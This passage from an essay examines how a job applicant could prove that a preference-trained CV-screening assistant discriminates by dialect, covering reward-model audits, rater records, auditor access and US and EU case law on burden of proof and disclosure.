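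Some measures vary much less between runs. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how far later training shifts a model's internal representations of social groups. Across three runs on each of two datasets, the standard deviation was 0.003. But a court would care more about who gets an interview than about these shifts, and a small internal change can still move an applicant across a cut-off.

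If one run of preference training costs $15,000 in computing (another invented figure), the eight runs cost $120,000 before the expert's fees. Most people could not spend that much over one lost job, but a large group of claimants could. The expert would also need the starting model, the votes and preferably the developer's own code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that work. An outsider who had to find those settings from scratch might end up testing a different training process.

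### Cheaper tests

An expert can test the first link without retraining the assistant. The expert fits two reward models to the same votes, using a different aggregation rule for each, and compares how they score matched answers. Demir and colleagues used a similar approach with Skywork. They kept each answer identical and changed only the group named in the prompt.

For the CV assistant, the expert would compare two assessments of the same CV that differ only in whether they mark it down for dialect. In the earlier example, the pooled reward model scores the harsher assessment 0.32 higher, while the equal-weight model scores the milder one 0.41 higher. This would be good evidence that the rule changed the scores, but it would not show whether the rule affected who gets an interview.

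A test of intermediate strength is to have the starting model write 16 assessments of each CV, and then to keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Doing this with both reward models shows roughly which way each would push the assistant, and it requires no reinforcement learning.

The expert could also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In the example, the ratio falls from 0.86 before preference training to 0.60 after it. This points to preference training as a whole, but it does not separate the effect of the aggregation rule from the effects of the raters' opinions, the choice of prompts or anything else the developer changed at that stage. Comparing different generations of finished models, as Gao and colleagues did, provides even weaker evidence.

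### Auditing the raters' records

The votes are evidence if the developer recorded who cast them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses such records to infer the rules that different demographic groups seem to follow when they judge whether content is safe. Under most groups' rules, some items that the majority had called safe were unsafe, and a model trained on the majority's labels would never learn this. An expert could use a similar method to find out whether Black raters consistently rejected assessments that penalised dialect.

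Sparse records make it hard to prove that a training choice caused the harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied hate-speech labels and suggested, without testing this, that reward models might also treat contested judgements as settled. Each post had only three raters, so when they split two to one, the researchers could not tell whether the dissenter held a different view or had misread the post.

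If nobody recorded the raters' backgrounds, an auditor can still examine the text they judged. *Rejected Dialects* sampled up to 30,000 items from each public preference dataset it could identify and estimated how much of the text resembled African American Language. Such an estimate helps establish whether raters saw the dialect, but not how they rated it.

The most detailed proposal for auditing rater data comes from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They are concerned with stress, not race. Raters who spend long periods reading distressing material may start to prefer unusually comforting answers, and training may then pass that preference on to the model. Their formula for the effect on the votes is:

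$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

p₀ is the share of votes that an answer would normally get, f is the fraction of votes that stress affects, and δ is how much stress changes the probability that each of those votes favours the answer. If stress affects 20% of votes and makes each 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, that answer's share rises from 50% to 53%. The reward gap then grows by about 0.12. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the odds of the finished model giving the comforting answer rise by a factor of about 3.3.

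The same formula applies to the CV example. If everyone voted like group B, style X would get 10% of the votes. But the 80% of raters in group A are 60 percentage points more likely to choose it, so its share is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58%. Collecting more votes from the same mix of raters would not change that share.

A large workforce can provide less evidence than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates' judgements, give about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

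The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral and the rest about trauma, loneliness or risks to safety. It would sample at least five answers to each prompt and check whether comforting language increases only where the theory predicts. The researchers plan to start with three checkpoints of Tulu 3, an openly available model. The framework has no results yet, and the researchers acknowledge that even a positive result would not prove that the raters' stress was the cause. Proving that would require a controlled experiment or records of individual raters, which companies keep private.

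Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts votes that they held back from training. If those votes come from the same raters as the training votes, they contain the same bias, and the reward model passes the test despite this bias.

### What queries cannot reveal

An outsider often has black-box access, meaning they can put questions to a system and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Such access could be enough for our applicant to show that the assistant marks down dialect.

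Testing the finished system's outputs would not explain why it treats groups differently. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately, and a reward model is usually not part of the finished system. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it. With "outside-the-box" access, they can read the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Such access can reveal, to take one of the paper's examples, an unrepresentative group of raters. Auditors need both kinds of access to run the retraining experiment.

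### Proof in a US court

An American applicant has to file her complaint before she has seen any of this. Under *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and general research may not be enough. In *Mandala v. NTT Data* (2020), an IT company withdrew job offers to two Black men because of their criminal convictions. The men cited national figures on racial differences in conviction rates. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not shown that the figures held for people qualified for those jobs. A claimant who relied on published tests of other companies' reward models would have a similar problem.

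Courts are more flexible when the defendant holds the missing facts, and may let a claimant plead them "on information and belief". But under *Inclusive Communities*, judges in housing cases should look for facts or statistics showing a causal link at the pleading stage, and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would set a similar standard in employment cases. A claimant challenging the aggregation rule may therefore need information from the developer's records before the case gets far enough to obtain them.

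If a plaintiff's complaint survives a motion to dismiss, she can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* points out that discovery in a disparate impact case may also reveal that a model classifies people by race, which would support a claim of disparate treatment. In July 2025, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* ordered Workday to list the employers that had enabled its AI features. That list helps identify affected applicants, but it doesn't explain how the AI was trained.

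The federal rules let each side test or sample electronic material as well as read it. An applicant could reasonably rely on this to run thousands of CVs through the assistant, but would have a weaker basis for making a developer carry out new training runs, because those would create evidence that doesn't yet exist. Discovery must also be proportionate to the case. If only the employer is a defendant, the applicant has to subpoena the developer, and the court must protect the developer from undue burden.

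Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. US judges can order disclosure and restrict it to lawyers and experts. To make this safer, Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let an expert run tests through a controlled connection without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The SafeRent settlement went further and gave outside validators, whom the plaintiffs approve, a role in checking the company's future scoring systems.

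Missing votes are harder to deal with. A company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a developer that deleted its rater records years earlier may have done nothing wrong. Even if a party should have kept electronic records, a judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Starr's *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims* looks at a California case over Meta's use of AI in layoffs for lessons about which evidence claimants should preserve.

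Before accepting the retraining experiment as evidence, the judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable. Judges often ask about a method's error rate, and an expert who has done several runs can give one. In a housing case, the experiment should also meet the "robust causality" requirement better than most evidence does, because it changes only the disputed policy.

### The presumption in EU law

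EU law eases the claimant's initial burden of proof. Under the rule that member states had to adopt for sex discrimination, and that later directives repeat, the claimant must first prove enough facts for a court to presume direct or indirect discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was no discrimination (quoted in Stacey, 2014).

This rule grew out of *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989). Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid individual supplements based on criteria such as mobility, training and seniority. A union showed that men earned more on average than women in the same wage groups, but no woman could work out why her pay was lower. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number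 of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

The reasoning applies quite well to an AI system whose scores nobody can explain. An applicant who could show the gap between 40% and 24% would have a good argument that the employer must explain it. She would not have to trace the gap back to the raters. An employer that could not explain it would have to press its vendor for answers.

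The union in *Danfoss* had the pay figures, but a job applicant rarely knows how other applicants fared. In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), a man turned away from a training course believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman the university had accepted, and asked for details of the other applicants. The CJEU held that EU law gave him no right to them, but that a national court must make sure a refusal to disclose does not make the rule on proof ineffective. Confidentiality rules might also limit any access he did get.

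The CJEU went a little further in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German company seeking an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She had no right to know whether it had hired someone else. But the court said that the company's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination, as could its not disputing her qualifications.

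*Meister* gives defendants a reason to disclose information, and US law has no close equivalent. An employer that refuses to release any results from the CV assistant risks having that refusal count against it. The ruling concerned a company that was withholding its own information, so it is less clear what follows if the employer answers honestly that only the vendor knows how the votes were combined.

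### Explanations and access to documents

Data protection law offers another way to get information. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her uncreditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that explaining more would reveal a trade secret.

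The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency cites trade secrets or other people's privacy, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

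This could help our applicant considerably with the last step in the causal chain. If the employer had to explain how different wording in her CV would have changed her result, she might learn that dialect mattered. It would help her much less with the votes, because they are opinions about sample assessments and contain none of her data. The right to an explanation also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although *SCHUFA* extended that category to include a score on which someone else relies heavily.

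When a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles that person to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human makes the final decision, but an employer can give the explanation without knowing anything about raters.

Article 77 is more useful for claims about training, but only public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can use it. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires, though that documentation need not record who cast which vote. If the documents do not settle whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. Because the article refers to testing the system, it is hard to read as a power to order retraining.

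In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. That presumption would have addressed the hardest part of a claim about training, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It contains rules on disclosure and presumptions of causation. But it compensates for death, injury, and damage to property or data, and its recitals state that discrimination does not by itself give rise to liability. If a rejection made someone clinically ill, she could claim for the illness, since the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, but she would still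 have to show that the assistant was unsafe enough to count as defective.

### *Bridges* and the Proctorio case

Two European cases over camera software came out differently, mainly because the claimants relied on different duties.

South Wales Police used facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public bodies in Britain to consider how their activities affect equality. The police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, or had anyone independent check it.

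The software's maker would not reveal the details of its training data, and an expert for Bridges said that he could not assess the software for bias without them. The court accepted that the maker might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty to check for bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. Bridges won because the police had failed to check, so he did not have to prove that the training data had caused bias or harm.

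The Dutch case concerned Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams during online exams. A Black student at VU Amsterdam had trouble logging in during the pandemic because the software did not recognise her face. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, relying partly on research showing that facial recognition generally works less well on darker skin. A US court that followed *Mandala* might well have wanted evidence about Proctorio itself. After the Institute's finding, the university had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated, as PrivacyWeb's *eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* reports.

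According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023), the university succeeded in showing that the student's problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software first, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. It did find that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, which it had left for seven months.

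The Institute was lenient on the point that decided *Bridges*. Dijkgraaf (2022), the Dutch education minister, had told parliament the year before that educational institutions are responsible for providing an environment free of discrimination. But the case involved no duty like Britain's, so the Institute considered only whether the software had disadvantaged this student.

An employer could answer our applicant in the same way, by proving that she lacked a required qualification. That would probably defeat her claim, even if the assistant rejected many other Black applicants because of dialect. Applicants to a British police force or council could instead rely on *Bridges* and ask what the employer had done to check its vendor's software. The duty in *Bridges* applies only to public bodies and others that carry out public functions, so it would not help against most private employers.

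### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that discrimination can be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided the law makes companies keep the necessary records and open them to scrutiny. A human recruiter can hide her reasons, or not know them. An algorithm's builders have to choose an outcome to predict, the inputs and a training procedure, and an investigator can examine each choice and test what would have happened with a different one.

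Retraining a model with one choice changed can test whether that choice caused the harm, an experiment nobody can run on a human recruiter's upbringing. This supports the argument that discrimination is easier to prove in algorithms than in people. But that argument is mostly about systems that predict a measurable outcome, whereas a reward model predicts opinions and is several stages removed from the decision. Developers may also have discarded the training records.

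Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) were more doubtful about EU law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. They reviewed the case law and found that courts decide case by case whom to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and which statistics count, so a developer cannot simply program a legal threshold into its tests. They suggested that companies routinely publish a statistic called conditional demographic disparity as a starting point. In the CV example, Black applicants are 95 of the 395 people rejected (24%) but 30 of the 230 who advance (13%). The statistic repeats that comparison within groups of similar applicants, such as those with the same qualifications. A judge would still have to decide which qualifications are a fair basis for grouping people.

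Philipp Hacker's *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that victims rarely have enough evidence to establish a presumption of discrimination, and that data protection law could supply it through access rights, impact assessments and investigations by data protection authorities. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since strengthened access rights. For reward models, though, an investigation looks more promising than an applicant's access request. Votes that a developer can link to individual raters are those raters' personal data, and a data protection authority can demand access to personal data that it needs for its work.

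Access does not guarantee reliable evidence. Black, Gillis and Hall warned in *D-hacking* (2024) that a developer could, intentionally or not, choose among many models and report one that looks fair on a particular sample. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

Suppose that, in the CV example, the gap under the pooled rule averages 16 percentage points and varies by 6 points from run to run. A developer that trains ten copies and reports the one with the smallest gap would, on average, report a gap of about 7 points. If that gap persists with new applicants, the developer has found a better assistant and should use it. But it has not shown that pooling the votes is harmless, because the other nine copies used the same rule. The applicant's expert could mislead the court just as easily by reporting the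 worst copy. Judges can reduce the risk by requiring both experts to commit to the number of runs, the cut-off and the test CVs in advance, and to report every result.
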